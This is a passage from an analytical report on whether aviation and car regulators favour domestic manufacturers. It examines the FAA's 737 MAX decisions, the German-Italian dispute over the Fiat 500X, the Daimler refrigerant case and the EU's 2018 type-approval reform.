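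Congress later ordered an outside review of the method, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The reviewers found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method and no formal training programme, The Columbian reported. A shortage of experts can explain a poor estimate, but not the FAA's refusal to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the reviewers.

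At a House hearing in December 2019, Dickson defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying. According to Aerospace America, the FAA had believed the emergency directive was sufficient for the time being. Dickson also said the agency had not really known the root cause of the crash. But he later acknowledged in written answers that, after the accident, the FAA knew a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down.

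On 17 December 2018 Boeing told FAA officials that it had not analysed certain failures involving false sensor readings and had not repeated its failure analysis after redesigning MCAS, but maintained that none of this broke the rules. On 14 February 2019 Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed DeFazio and a colleague, who recalled that the FAA described the crash as a "one-off". Bahrami later told the House committee that he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

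No foreign authority grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash either. That weakens the case for favouritism, although they had less information than the FAA. The FAA had published its directive but not its prediction of 15 crashes, which became public only at the December 2019 hearing.

### The groundings of March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on Sunday 10 March. Over the next three days the main authorities grounded the aircraft in the following order.

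| Date | Authority | Main reason for grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off |
| 12 March | EASA | It could not rule out that the crashes had similar causes |
| 13 March | Canada | Satellite data showed similarities between the two flight paths |
| 13 March, hours after Canada | FAA | Refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site |

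Australia, Singapore, Malaysia, Britain and several other countries had also suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights by 12 March 2019. That evening the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify it.

Elwell was probably right that the foreign authorities had no better data, but they applied a different burden of proof. China and EASA grounded the aircraft until someone could show that the crashes had separate causes. The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause before it would ground the aircraft. If anything, the FAA had more reason to suspect a common cause, because it had predicted further crashes from a fault it knew Boeing had not yet fixed.

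Some of the FAA's own engineers agreed with the foreign authorities. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that individual engineers had recommended grounding the aircraft because the crashes looked similar, but officials in Washington and Seattle decided against it. On 12 March one engineer drafted a new analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. Shepardson, covering the report for Reuters, wrote that an FAA official took the draft to mean a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days. Under the December assumptions, the chance would have been less than 1 percent for the 387 aircraft then in service.

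Because detailed flight data were missing, the engineer never finished the draft and no manager reviewed it. Press accounts describe this differently. Wallace wrote for CNN that the FAA had initially overridden its engineers, but also that competing data suggested the crashes were unrelated. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* describes the agency as having only waited for better data. Both descriptions are accurate, but by waiting, the FAA also decided to let passengers keep flying in the aircraft.

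The FAA changed its position largely because of evidence from Boeing. On the morning of 13 March, company staff showed Bahrami overlaid traces of the two flights. They also told him that investigators had found a part showing that the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to activate. Bahrami said he then walked to Elwell's office and told him to ground the fleet. He acted quickly once he had the evidence, but he had depended on the manufacturer to supply it.

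Some of the stricter authorities had reasons to be harsh on Boeing. Airbus is European, and China was developing an airliner to compete with the 737. But Australia and Singapore build no airliners, and Chinese airlines flew nearly 100 of the aircraft, more than the 74 at American airlines, so China's decision was expensive at home. American airlines had only 19 percent of the fleet, so most of the passengers at risk were probably flying with foreign airlines, while much of the cost to Boeing would fall in the United States. A home regulator has most reason to be lenient in that situation, but this doesn't prove that the FAA weighed those costs.

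### What foreign authorities required before the aircraft returned

In April 2019 EASA set four conditions for letting the 737 MAX fly again in Europe:

- EASA itself would approve Boeing's design changes and would not rely on the FAA's findings.
- It would carry out a broader review of the design, including parts it had previously left to the FAA.
- Investigators had to understand the two crashes well enough.
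- Pilots had to receive adequate training.

The FAA lifted its grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020. According to HSToday, it had judged the design changes itself rather than delegating those findings to Boeing's unit. Canada and EASA followed in January 2021, and China issued its conditions for return in December 2021.

Canada and EASA also added a procedure that the FAA had not required, allowing pilots to pull a circuit breaker to stop the control column from shaking continuously when a faulty sensor falsely indicates a stall. EASA temporarily barred the aircraft from some high-precision landing approaches. These differences were small compared with the disagreement of March 2019. By the time it reviewed the redesigned aircraft, the FAA was examining MCAS closely, and it reached much the same view as the foreign authorities.

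### Germany, Italy and the Fiat 500X

Italy had approved the diesel Fiat 500X. In May 2016 Germany's regulator, the KBA, accused Fiat of using software that switched off the car's exhaust treatment after 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test of about 20 minutes, according to Autocar's *Fiat accused of defeat device use on 500X*. Harald Wester, Fiat Chrysler's chief technical officer, denied this before the European Parliament's EMIS committee. He said the car met the Euro 6 limit in the regulatory test, but Volkswagen's cars had also met the limit in that test.

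Only Italy could withdraw the approval. The German transport ministry sent its measurements to Rome and the European Commission, Fortune (2016) reported. According to Digital Trends, the Commission replied that the matter was "first and foremost a dialogue between the two member states concerned". Italy's authority said it had tested the Fiat 500 and found no illegal software, but did not mention the 500X.

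Any German action against Fiat also carried a risk for Volkswagen. Germany was Fiat Chrysler's second-largest market in Europe, and Fortune expected action there to provoke a reaction in Italy, where Volkswagen faced civil lawsuits and a criminal investigation. Two countries with carmakers to protect can both gain by not pursuing each other's, so a lack of foreign complaints about a car is weak evidence that it complies with the rules.

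The dispute escalated in January 2017, after US authorities accused Fiat Chrysler of emissions violations. Dobrindt, the German transport minister, called for several of the company's models to be recalled, and the Commission said it had repeatedly asked Italy for "convincing responses", ANSA (2017) reported. The Italian transport ministry cleared the company that same month, according to Gardner Web.

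The Commission's mediation ended on 14 March 2017, when the German and Italian governments agreed on the "need to take measures" on the 500X (ANSA, 2017). Italy told Germany about a service campaign by the manufacturer. EUobserver's *Much remains unclear after German-Italian spat on Fiat* pointed out that this left it unclear whether Germany still stood by its accusation or Italy had accepted it. Within three weeks, Germany reported another defeat device in the same model, which stopped part of the exhaust treatment after 90 minutes. Autovista24's *Diplomatic row escalates further as Germany claim found new defeat device* (2017) reports that Italy still maintained that Fiat's cars contained none. In May 2017, the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Italy over its handling of the car.

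The Fiat dispute is the clearest example of home bias among these cases, because both governments took the position that suited their own carmakers. Germany's charge was still credible. A timer that runs out just after the official test ends is hard to explain as engine protection, and the Commission, which had no carmaker of its own, thought Italy had a case to answer. The KBA had also ordered Volkswagen to remove test-detecting software, so it had held a German company to the same standard. It was more lenient towards German thermal windows, but those depend on temperature and are easier to defend than a timer.

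The case also shows how little a foreign regulator could do before 2018. The KBA had equipment, measurements and a minister willing to accuse Fiat in public, but after ten months it had only an agreement on unspecified measures, and the Italian approval still stood.

### Daimler's air-conditioning refrigerant

A court ruled against Germany's regulator over its treatment of Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars. The dispute began before the diesel scandal and was about the refrigerant in car air conditioning. From 2011, an EU directive banned new approvals for cars using a refrigerant with a global warming potential above 150, meaning that a kilogram warms the climate more than 150 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The old refrigerant, R134a, had a value of about 1,300, and European carmakers had agreed to replace it with R1234yf, which had a value of 4.

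The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2018) sets out what happened next:

1. Between March 2011 and October 2012 the KBA approved three Daimler models on the basis that they would use the new refrigerant. The Commission tolerated the old one until the end of 2012, because the Japanese tsunami had disrupted supplies.
2. In September 2012 Daimler told the German authorities that the new refrigerant could catch fire, and said it intended to keep using the old one.
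3. From 1 January to 26 June 2013 it sold 133,713 cars with the old refrigerant, contrary to their approvals. In March the KBA ordered it to comply or lose the approvals at the end of June.
4. In May and June the KBA let Daimler add new variants to an approval from 2008, to which the ban did not apply. Daimler then stopped production under the three newer approvals, four days before the KBA's deadline.
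5. By 8 October 2013 the first phase of the authorities' safety tests had found no significant probability of a serious risk.
6. On 23 March 2017 the KBA ordered Daimler to convert the 133,713 cars. Daimler challenged the order.

Germany argued that it had acted proportionately. Like Daimler, the carmakers' association and even Deutsche Umwelthilfe had run tests and considered the refrigerant dangerous. Germany said that converting the cars immediately was impossible, and that ordering it would have taken them off the road at great cost to their owners and to Daimler.

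The European Court of Justice accepted part of this argument, holding that an authority with solid evidence of a serious danger may investigate before it orders a recall. But once the tests fail to establish the danger, the authority must enforce the rules as soon as possible, and it may not decide whether the common standard is worth enforcing. The KBA had waited almost three and a half years after the first test results. The Court found that Germany had broken EU law by failing to restore compliance in time and to apply penalties.

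The Court rejected the Commission's third complaint, that Germany had helped Daimler evade the ban by extending the 2008 approval. The Commission had relied on the cars' trade names and had not shown that the cars were technically identical. The law also let manufacturers define a vehicle type broadly and use the old refrigerant in new cars under old approvals until 2017. The extension therefore benefited Daimler but was lawful, and the number of non-compliant cars was reduced from the Commission's figure of about 800,000 to 133,713.

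France was stricter than Germany and used the six-month emergency remedy to refuse to register the Daimler cars. Mercedes-Benz France challenged the refusal, and France's highest administrative court annulled it, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *France allows Daimler to continue to use R134a in its MAC systems*. France has carmakers that compete with Daimler, so its refusal is weaker evidence than the judgment against Germany.

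Lack of capacity cannot explain the delay after October 2013, because the KBA knew which cars broke the rules and which refrigerant they used, and it had its own test results. The duty to enforce the approvals was also much clearer than the engine-protection exception. Even after losing in court, Germany was slow to act, and the Commission sent it another formal notice, according to Cooling Post's *EC urges Germany to comply with MAC directive judgement*.

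### Evidence against favouritism

The diesel scandal provides the broadest evidence against home bias, because the other EU authorities had not looked for defeat devices either. The Netherlands, Luxembourg and other states with little or no car industry to protect could have found Volkswagen's software but did not. Loyalty to a German company cannot explain their failure, although some may have wanted Volkswagen's approval fees.

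The FAA also acted promptly against Boeing in January 2013, when it grounded the 787 within a day of the second battery incident. It did so before EASA acted, although nobody had died and foreign airlines owned most of the roughly 50 aircraft in service. If the FAA had simply been protecting Boeing's exports, it would have waited. But the evidence was easier to interpret than in March 2019, because investigators had two burnt batteries to examine.

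In American emissions enforcement, the same regulator judges domestic and foreign companies. In December 2023 the US Department of Justice announced that Cummins, an engine maker based in Indiana, would pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. The government alleged that about 630,000 Ram pickup trucks had defeat devices and that another 330,000 had undisclosed emission software. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing.

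Cummins's penalty comes to about $1,750 per truck, or about $2,700 counting only the trucks with alleged defeat devices. Volkswagen's US civil penalties come to about $2,500 per car, so the two companies paid similar civil penalties per vehicle. But Volkswagen also paid a criminal fine larger than its civil penalties, while Cummins faced no criminal charge. Favouritism could explain that difference, and so could Volkswagen's long denials.

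The Cummins case was not isolated. In 1998 the US government reached settlements worth about $1 billion with seven makers of lorry engines, most of them American. But most of the people who breathe these lorries' exhaust live in the United States, so leniency would have harmed the government's own residents. American strictness towards Cummins is therefore weak evidence of how a home regulator treats a product that mainly harms people abroad.

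### The missing statistical evidence

No published study appears to have measured home bias statistically in type approval, vehicle recalls or emissions enforcement. The evidence comes from individual cases, which may overstate the bias. Journalists and parliaments investigate scandals, but they rarely report on a home regulator that quietly made a domestic company change its design.

A useful study would need several authorities to judge the same products, some domestic and some foreign. Home bias would then be

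(H<sub>d</sub> − F<sub>d</sub>) − (H<sub>f</sub> − F<sub>f</sub>),

where H is the share of products that the home regulator clears and F the share of the same products that other authorities clear. The letter d marks the regulator's domestic products and f foreign ones. Suppose the KBA cleared 80 percent of German cars and the other authorities 60 percent of the same cars, while the KBA cleared 65 percent of foreign cars and the others 60 percent. The KBA would be 20 points more lenient on German cars and 5 points more lenient on foreign ones, and the estimated home bias would be 15 points. Subtracting the second gap removes any general leniency towards the whole industry.

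Researchers cannot get these numbers from the records of the old type-approval system, because only one authority judged each model and almost no application ended in a formal refusal. The samples are also small. If an authority acted against 40 percent of suspicious foreign models and 30 percent of domestic ones, a study would need about 350 models of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, but the German commission of inquiry tested only 53 cars in total. The problem is worse in aviation, because only a few manufacturers build large airliners and serious design faults are rare.

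### Four explanations compared

Favouritism depends on how important a company is to the country, while a captured regulator is biased towards its industry, whoever owns the companies. Either may occur alongside a lack of capacity or unclear law, but the four explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Case that fits best | Evidence that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
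| Favouritism | The regulator is lenient to domestic companies and stricter with comparable foreign ones | Italy's clearance of Fiat | The FAA's grounding of the 787; US penalties on Cummins |
| Capture | Managers side with companies they deal with regularly, even against their own specialists | The FAA's decisions on the 737 MAX rudder cable and 787 lightning protection | The KBA's orders to remove defeat devices from German cars |
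| Lack of capacity | Errors affect domestic and foreign products alike and become rarer with more staff, equipment or information | The FAA's estimate of pilot error in December 2018 | Germany's delay over Daimler after October 2013 |
| Unclear law | Authorities disagree regardless of nationality, and converge once a court or legislator settles the meaning | The KBA's first decisions on thermal windows | The KBA's defence of thermal windows after the court rulings |

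Limited capacity explains much of why regulators missed problems. Before 2015 the European authorities all failed in the same way, and the FAA's engineers did not know how MCAS worked. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA broadly followed its risk assessment process after the crashes, but that its guidance was more than ten years old and it lacked data on pilots' reactions.

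A lack of information explains much less about what regulators did once they knew the facts. The KBA knew that Daimler was selling cars that broke the terms of their approval, and it knew the emissions of Volkswagen's repaired Golf when it cleared the update. FAA managers had their engineers' advice on the rudder cable. In each case the regulator understood the problem and chose the option that was cheaper for the manufacturer, so these decisions are the best evidence of leniency.

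These comparisons do not settle whether home regulators acted from favouritism or capture. The KBA works mainly with carmakers that build in Germany, and the FAA deals with only one American maker of large airliners, so the national champion and the familiar client are usually the same company. Bahrami, for example, spent four years at a trade association that represents Boeing before he returned to the FAA in July 2017, a few months after the agency had certified the 737 MAX. His attitude to Boeing could have come from concern for American exports, long acquaintance with the industry or an honest belief that pilots would cope. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a case in which a regulator had an equally close relationship with a foreign company whose success did not matter to the regulator's own country.

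## The European Union's 2018 type-approval reform

Since September 2020, any EU member state has been able to ban or recall a car on its own territory, even if another state approved it. The Commission can also test cars, order measures across the EU and fine manufacturers. These powers come from *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which replaced the 2007 directive.

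National authorities still grant every approval, and an approval from one state is still valid in all the others. A German carmaker can go to the KBA as before. But other authorities can now challenge the KBA's decision, and the Commission can settle the dispute.

### Checks on cars already on sale

Member states had mostly neglected their duty to check cars after approval, so Article 8 now sets a minimum number of tests. Each year a country must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. At least 20 percent of this minimum must be emission tests covering every emission requirement for the model.

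A country with 2.8 million new registrations, about as many as Germany, therefore owes

2,800,000 / 40,000 = 70 tests,

and at least 0.2 × 70 = 14 of them must measure emissions. For comparison, Germany's commission of inquiry tested 53 cars in the seven months after the diesel scandal broke.

The emissions quota applies only to authorities that carry out more than five tests. A country with 200,000 registrations or fewer must carry out five tests, none of which has to measure emissions. A country can also ask another to do its tests, or pay the Commission to do the emissions tests.

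Fourteen emission tests a year are unlikely to catch a cheating model by chance. Suppose 300 models are on sale, one has a defeat device, and an authority picks 14 different models at random each year. Its chance of picking the cheating model is 14/300, or about 5 percent a year and 21 percent over five years. An EU market of 12 million new vehicles would require about 300 tests, including 60 for emissions. If the states divided the models among themselves, the chance of testing the cheating model would rise to 20 percent a year and 67 percent over five years. The chance would be much lower if every authority tested the same best-selling cars.

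Under Article 8, authorities must consider risk, well-founded complaints and results from recognised outside testers when choosing what to test. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, tests for defeat devices should also be unpredictable and include modified conditions. This addresses the predictability that Volkswagen's software exploited. But tests "comparable to type-approval tests" count towards the binding quota, so an authority can meet it without running any unpredictable tests.

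Article 6 also requires states to separate the officials who approve cars from those who check them later. The two groups may work in the same organisation if they have separate management. Germany has kept both in the KBA, so a poor test result can still reflect badly on the authority that has to act on it.

Four smaller rules deal with other problems that the diesel scandal exposed.

| Weakness in the old system | New rule | Article |
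|---|---|---|
| The KBA never asked to see engine software | Market surveillance authorities must obtain any software and algorithms they consider necessary for their checks | 8(8) |
| Independent groups struggled to test cars | Manufacturers must give qualified outside testers the data they need, including the settings of the approval test | 13(10) |
| An authority might not know that another had refused a model | States must publish lists of the approvals they grant, amend, refuse or withdraw | 12(4) |
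| The ban on defeat devices covered only emissions | Manufacturers may not design any system to change its performance in a test and then break the rules in normal use | 13(5) |

### Acting without the approving authority

In the dispute over the Fiat 500X, Germany had measurements that pointed to a defeat device, but only Italy could withdraw the approval. Articles 51 to 53 now give the state that finds a problem a way to act on it:

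1. An authority that has sufficient reason to suspect a car evaluates it. The manufacturer and the approving authority must cooperate and hand over relevant test results.
2. If the car breaks the rules, the authority requires the manufacturer to correct it within a reasonable period.
3. If the manufacturer fails to do so, or the risk is urgent, the authority can stop sales and registrations on its own market or recall the cars there.
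4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have one month to object.
5. If nobody objects, the other states must take similar measures. If a state or the Commission objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides what all the states must do.

Article 54 provides a similar procedure for the approval itself. An authority that finds an approval unlawful must refuse to recognise it. If the granting authority agrees within a month, it withdraws the approval. If it objects, the Commission decides whether the refusal was justified.

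Under these rules, Germany could have ordered Fiat to change the software in cars sold in Germany. Italy's objection would then have led to a binding decision, which the Commission's mediation in 2017 could not produce. But the regulation sets no deadline for that decision, so a dispute could still drag on while the cars stay on the road in other countries.

A state also has to be willing to start the procedure. Germany risked Italian action against Volkswagen when it accused Fiat, and the reform does not reduce that risk. A country without carmakers has less to fear, but it usually has fewer engineers too. To help such countries, the preamble states that they should be able to rely on another state's test results without moving any cars.

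### The Commission's own tests and fines

EUbusiness explained that before the reform, the Commission could act only indirectly, for example by taking Germany to court over Daimler's refrigerant. Article 9 now requires the Commission to test vehicles at its own expense. It can select new cars for the manufacturer to supply, or use registered cars with the owners' consent. If it hires a technical service, it cannot use the one that carried out the approval tests. It must also publish its findings and name the manufacturer.

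When a car fails, the Commission can seek a recall across the EU under Article 53 or challenge the approval under Article 54. It cannot decide alone, because Article 83 requires it to submit such measures to a committee of member state representatives. If the committee delivers no opinion, the Commission cannot adopt the measure as it stands, but it can submit an amended version or go to an appeal committee. A government can therefore still defend its national champion at this stage, but it needs support from other member states.

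When the Commission orders a measure under Article 53, Article 85 lets it add a fine of up to €30,000 per vehicle. For 100,000 cars, the largest possible fine is

100,000 × €30,000 = €3 billion.

The maximum fine per car is in the same range as the $37,500 that US law allowed in the Volkswagen case. An actual fine would probably be lower, because the Commission must consider the seriousness of the infringement, the company's good faith and how well it cooperated.

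The Commission also may not fine a manufacturer on top of a national penalty for the same infringement, or proceed once a national authority has punished or cleared the company in a final decision. In a case involving 100,000 cars, a national fine of €5 million, the amount Volkswagen was fined in Germany for negligent supervision, might save the manufacturer from a Commission fine up to 600 times larger.

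The Commission could respond by taking the state to court for imposing too small a penalty, since Article 84 requires national penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. It could also argue that the national penalty covered only the cars sold in that state, because Article 84 ties the amount to the number sold there.

The power to fine took time to become usable. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1209* (2022) sets out how to calculate and collect fines, and the Commission adopted it in May 2022, 20 months after the main regulation began to apply. In 2024 the EU also extended the list of offences that member states must punish to include designing a car with a manipulation device that makes it appear to comply.

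### Technical services

Technical services still carry out or witness the approval tests, and manufacturers can still choose and pay the service they use. The European Union tried to protect the services' independence through stricter conditions and more inspections. Article 69 forbids them to design, make, supply or maintain the vehicles they test, and requires them to be free of financial pressure. A body that belongs to an industry association can still qualify if it shows that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. Article 72 lets a manufacturer use its own separate test department for certain listed requirements.

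Under Article 73, a company can become a technical service either through accreditation by its national accreditation body or through an inspection by the approval authority together with officials from at least two other states and the Commission. A German testing company that takes the first route can therefore qualify without a foreign official visiting its premises. Other states can read the assessment report and raise concerns, but the national authority makes the decision.

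A technical service's designation lasts no more than five years, and Article 76 requires an on-site assessment at least every 30 months. Under Article 77, the Commission can investigate a service on its own initiative. If the service no longer meets the conditions and its national authority does nothing, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation, again with the committee's involvement. Approvals based on the service's tests generally stay valid, but the authority must check whether the service's failings affected them.

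Such inspections are good at finding untrained staff or faulty equipment. They are less likely to reveal that a company runs no extra tests because it wants to keep a client. The rule against financial pressure is also hard to apply when the client pays the company and can switch to another.

### Reviews of the approval authorities and the enforcement forum

The regulation provides for the Commission to assess national approval authorities and for other authorities to review them. The European Parliament's summary, *Approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and their trailers*, mentions both, while the Council of the European Union's summary, *Approval and market surveillance for cars*, mentions only the Commission's assessments.

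| | Commission assessment (Article 10) | Peer evaluation (Article 67) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Procedures for granting approvals, checking production and supervising technical services, plus a random sample of approvals | How the authority assesses and monitors technical services |
| Reviewer | The Commission | Two approval authorities from other states, with the Commission if it chooses to join |
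| Frequency | Once in five years, or less often after a good first assessment | At least once every five years |
| Main exception | Authorities that have granted no EU approvals in the period | Authorities that designate only accredited technical services |

The Commission's assessment is broader, but its staff normally spend no more than two days at the authority's premises, and never more than three. At the rate the KBA reported to the Bundestag, it would issue at least 75,000 approvals in five years. Reviewers can ask for documents outside the visit, but they can examine only a small sample in depth. Their recommendations are not binding, although the member state must report on how it has responded.

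Peer evaluators may know more about the work, since they do it themselves. But other authorities will evaluate them in turn, which gives both sides a reason to avoid harsh criticism. Article 67 makes the authority under review responsible for the evaluation, though the evaluators choose which technical service to inspect.

Article 11 also created a Forum for Exchange of Information on Enforcement, to formalize the authorities' cooperation and make their interpretation of the rules more uniform. The Commission chairs it, and every member state sends officials from its approval and market surveillance authorities. They discuss unclear rules, test results, penalties and the outcome of both kinds of review.

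The forum tries to reach consensus, but a simple majority of states can adopt an opinion or recommendation. Each state has one vote, regardless of size. The opinions are advisory, but the Commission must take them into account when it adopts detailed rules. A majority opinion on thermal windows, for example, could show that an approval authority was using an unusually generous interpretation, but it could not force that authority to change its decision.

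### What was lost in the negotiations

The European Commission proposed the reform in January 2016, four months after the diesel scandal broke. Its explanation of the proposal cited a consultation with 40 relevant responses. Although 74 percent thought the framework was already fairly good, 47 percent considered its market surveillance rules ineffective and 2.9 percent considered them effective.

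The original plan would have ended direct payments from carmakers to technical services. A European Parliament committee also wanted member states to cover the costs of approval and surveillance, either from their own budgets or through fees on manufacturers, EUbusiness reported. Carmakers could still have borne the cost through those fees, but testing companies would no longer have depended on payments from the firms whose cars they tested.

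National governments removed the plan when they agreed their negotiating position on 29 May 2017, according to Transport & Environment's *MEPs and Commission must stand up for citizens*. The campaign group also complained that the governments had exempted national authorities from proper checks. It said Malta, which chaired the talks, had won support for checks on cars already on sale despite Germany's opposition to the reform.

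Greens/EFA likewise said that many states had fought the reform, "particularly Germany", and accused them of putting their car industries before public health. Both groups were campaigning for stricter rules. Their agreement is reasonable evidence that Germany resisted, but their account of its motive is an interpretation.

There was also a practical case for leaving most of the work with national authorities. According to the preamble, ensuring compliance should remain their key responsibility because it is closely tied to granting the approval and requires detailed knowledge of its contents. In 2017 few people outside the large national authorities had that knowledge. But the diesel scandal had shown that the authority that knows the most about a car may also be the least willing to reopen its own decision.

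Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 December 2017, and the Council adopted the regulation on 22 May 2018. The final text had the Commission conduct its own reviews of national authorities, which addressed one of Transport & Environment's complaints, but it did not restore the ban on direct payments.

Some members of the European Parliament had also wanted a separate EU agency to supervise car approval. The final regulation gave this work to the Commission instead. An agency could have built a specialist staff, as EASA has in aviation, and concentrated on enforcement. The Commission has to combine enforcement with industrial policy, and it needs the support of national governments on many other matters.

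### Road tests for emissions

The EU introduced a road test for emissions under separate rules. New models had to pass it from September 2017 and all new cars from September 2019. A driver takes the car on public roads in towns, in the countryside and on motorways for 90 to 120 minutes, while portable equipment measures the exhaust. Traffic, weather and the route vary, so software cannot recognise a fixed sequence of speeds as it could in the old laboratory test.

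At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, which meant 168 milligrams per kilometre for a Euro 6 diesel. The EU lowered this multiple to 1.43, or 114 milligrams, for new models from 2020. The test still covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a manufacturer can design a car to perform well within that range.

The road test probably did more than the new oversight rules to make new diesels cleaner, because every model had to pass it before going on sale. Lower emissions since 2017 are therefore weak evidence that national authorities have become stricter.

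### Test results up to 2026

The most detailed published results come from the Commission's own laboratories. In 2023 the laboratories found no violations in the standard laboratory and road tests, according to the Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024). One vehicle failed the durability test, which checks whether emission controls keep working as a car ages. No vehicle failed the official test for fuel vapour, but pilot tests pointed to some risk of non-compliance.

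The Joint Research Centre did find high emissions in other conditions. Some petrol cars produced a lot of carbon monoxide under heavy load, when the engine burns extra fuel. Manufacturers said this was necessary to protect some engines and their exhaust treatment. One diesel emitted relatively high NOx at high altitude because its software switched off exhaust gas recirculation.

The laboratories traced all these high emissions to auxiliary emission strategies, meaning software that changes emission control in particular conditions. National authorities had checked each strategy and, in principle, approved it. The KBA made the same kind of decision when it accepted Volkswagen's thermal window. The Commission can now detect high emissions itself, but the outcome still depends on how the approving authority interprets the exceptions to the defeat device ban.

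The approvals may still be sound, since some engines may need protection under heavy load and an authority may have examined the evidence carefully. But after the Court of Justice's 2022 rulings on thermal windows, a diesel that stops recirculating exhaust gas at altitude needs a strong justification. Article 54 lets the Commission and other member states challenge such an approval without waiting for the authority that granted it.

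Testing the exceptions also requires new methods. The Joint Research Centre's *European market surveillance of motor vehicles* (2023), which covers the 2022 programme, explains that approval procedures cannot verify some of the requirements. The Centre's staff proposed special procedures for these requirements and expected to revise the procedures with experience. A national authority that only repeats the approval tests would miss the problems that those tests miss.

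In June 2023 the ICCT, the research organisation behind the original American road tests, wrote to every market surveillance authority in the EU and the UK about older diesels. Its *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) warned that Euro 5 and early Euro 6 diesels still had high NOx emissions on the road, and reminded the authorities of their duty to test for illegal defeat devices. The reform covers these cars because its preamble says that authorities must check vehicles whether they were approved before or after the new rules.

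Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued over the KBA's clearance of the Golf Plus more than two years before the new regulation began to apply, so the judgments against that clearance are not a result of the reform. They show that private litigation can correct a home regulator even when governments do not challenge it.

### How member states have reported their checks

Member states have been slow to send the Commission their plans for checks, which Article 8 requires by 1 March every year. When the journalist Peter Teffer asked for the first year's plans in July 2021, the Commission identified plans from 17 of the 27 states. Six more, including Italy's, arrived later, according to correspondence he published (Teffer, 2021).

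The Commission initially refused to release any of them, arguing that publication would harm the checks. Teffer replied that manufacturers could not redesign cars already on the market, and that some states had published their plans without trouble. His point about redesign holds for hardware, but a manufacturer that knew which model an authority was about to test could change the software in existing cars. The Commission had much less reason to withhold the number of tests, which the public needs to judge whether a country meets its quota. It took almost nine months, until June 2022, to decide his appeal.

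Because having or lacking a plan does not prove whether a country carried out tests, the regulation also requires states to report results every two years and the Commission to publish a summary. States must also report their penalties each year, but a state that imposed none may send nothing. This makes it harder to distinguish a country without violations from one that did not look for them or punish them.

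Reporting was still poor in 2026. Every member state had to tell the Commission by 1 September 2025 how it had applied the approval and surveillance procedures. When Teffer (2026) requested these reports in May 2026, the Commission released documents from only three states by his count, including Finland and Latvia. The Commission therefore had little of the information that governments were supposed to provide for its evaluation of the whole regulation, which was due by 1 September 2026.

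In 2019, the European Court of Auditors reviewed the EU's response to the diesel scandal. The review helps explain the design of the reform, but it appeared more than a year before the regulation began to apply, so it could not measure the results.

### The simplification proposals

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a package to reduce costs for the car industry. According to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), only two of the package's nine amendments concerned Regulation 2018/858. One would create a category for electric cars up to 4.2 metres long, so that governments could offer them special support. The other would let the Commission set technical rules for how electric cars communicate with chargers and the power grid. Neither would weaken market surveillance or the powers of other states.

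The package also included a change to the low-temperature laboratory test under the coming Euro 7 emission standard. The Commission expected this change to save manufacturers between €155 million and €825 million in 2027. Any reduction in cold-weather testing deserves attention after the disputes over thermal windows, even though road tests also take place in cold weather.

The evaluation of the regulation could lead to larger changes. The Commission saw potential to reduce laboratory tests before approval and rely more on computer simulation and on monitoring cars in use. Better monitoring would fit the lessons of the diesel scandal, but member states would have to take their checks after sale seriously. Simulations could also make authorities more dependent on manufacturers, which know the most about the underlying models and data.

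In 2026 comments on the package, published by the Council of the European Union, Germany called for further simplification and less bureaucracy in the approval rules. It specifically suggested a modest change, deleting the rules on selling leftover cars after their approval has expired.

Moving oversight from national governments to the EU only partly removes the incentive to favour home carmakers. Although the Commission has little reason to favour a German carmaker over an Italian one, it has more reason to favour European carmakers over Chinese ones. In its reasons for the package, it described a competitive car industry as essential to Europe's "strategic autonomy" and said that Chinese competition had eroded European manufacturers' market share.

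## American certification since the crashes

In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing employees resume issuing the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX and 787. The agency had taken over this task for the MAX after the crashes and for the 787 after quality problems. Congress had tightened the rules on this kind of delegation in December 2020 but had not ended it. Foreign authorities now check more of Boeing's work themselves. In January 2026 the US president threatened Canada with tariffs because it had not approved several American business jets.

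### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the FAA may not delegate compliance findings or system safety assessments until it has validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. It may delegate them after that, and the Act does not permanently reserve any finding for the FAA. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to check how quickly pilots really respond before delegating the MCAS software to Boeing's unit.

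The disclosure rules respond more directly to MCAS. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA how its automated systems work and how they can fail, including every failure it rates as hazardous or catastrophic. It must also report any poor handling characteristic that it needs software to correct, a description that nearly fits MCAS. The duty continues after certification. If the manufacturer later makes a significant design change, it must reassess the system's safety using realistic pilot response times and give the FAA the underlying data. Flight manuals must describe automated flight controls, so Boeing could no longer ask to leave such a system out.

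The FAA can fine a manufacturer up to $1 million for each failure to disclose. That is small compared with the discount Boeing had promised Southwest if its pilots needed simulator training. Congress dealt with this incentive more effectively by banning rebates that depend on how much training pilots need.

Other provisions protect the authorized representatives:

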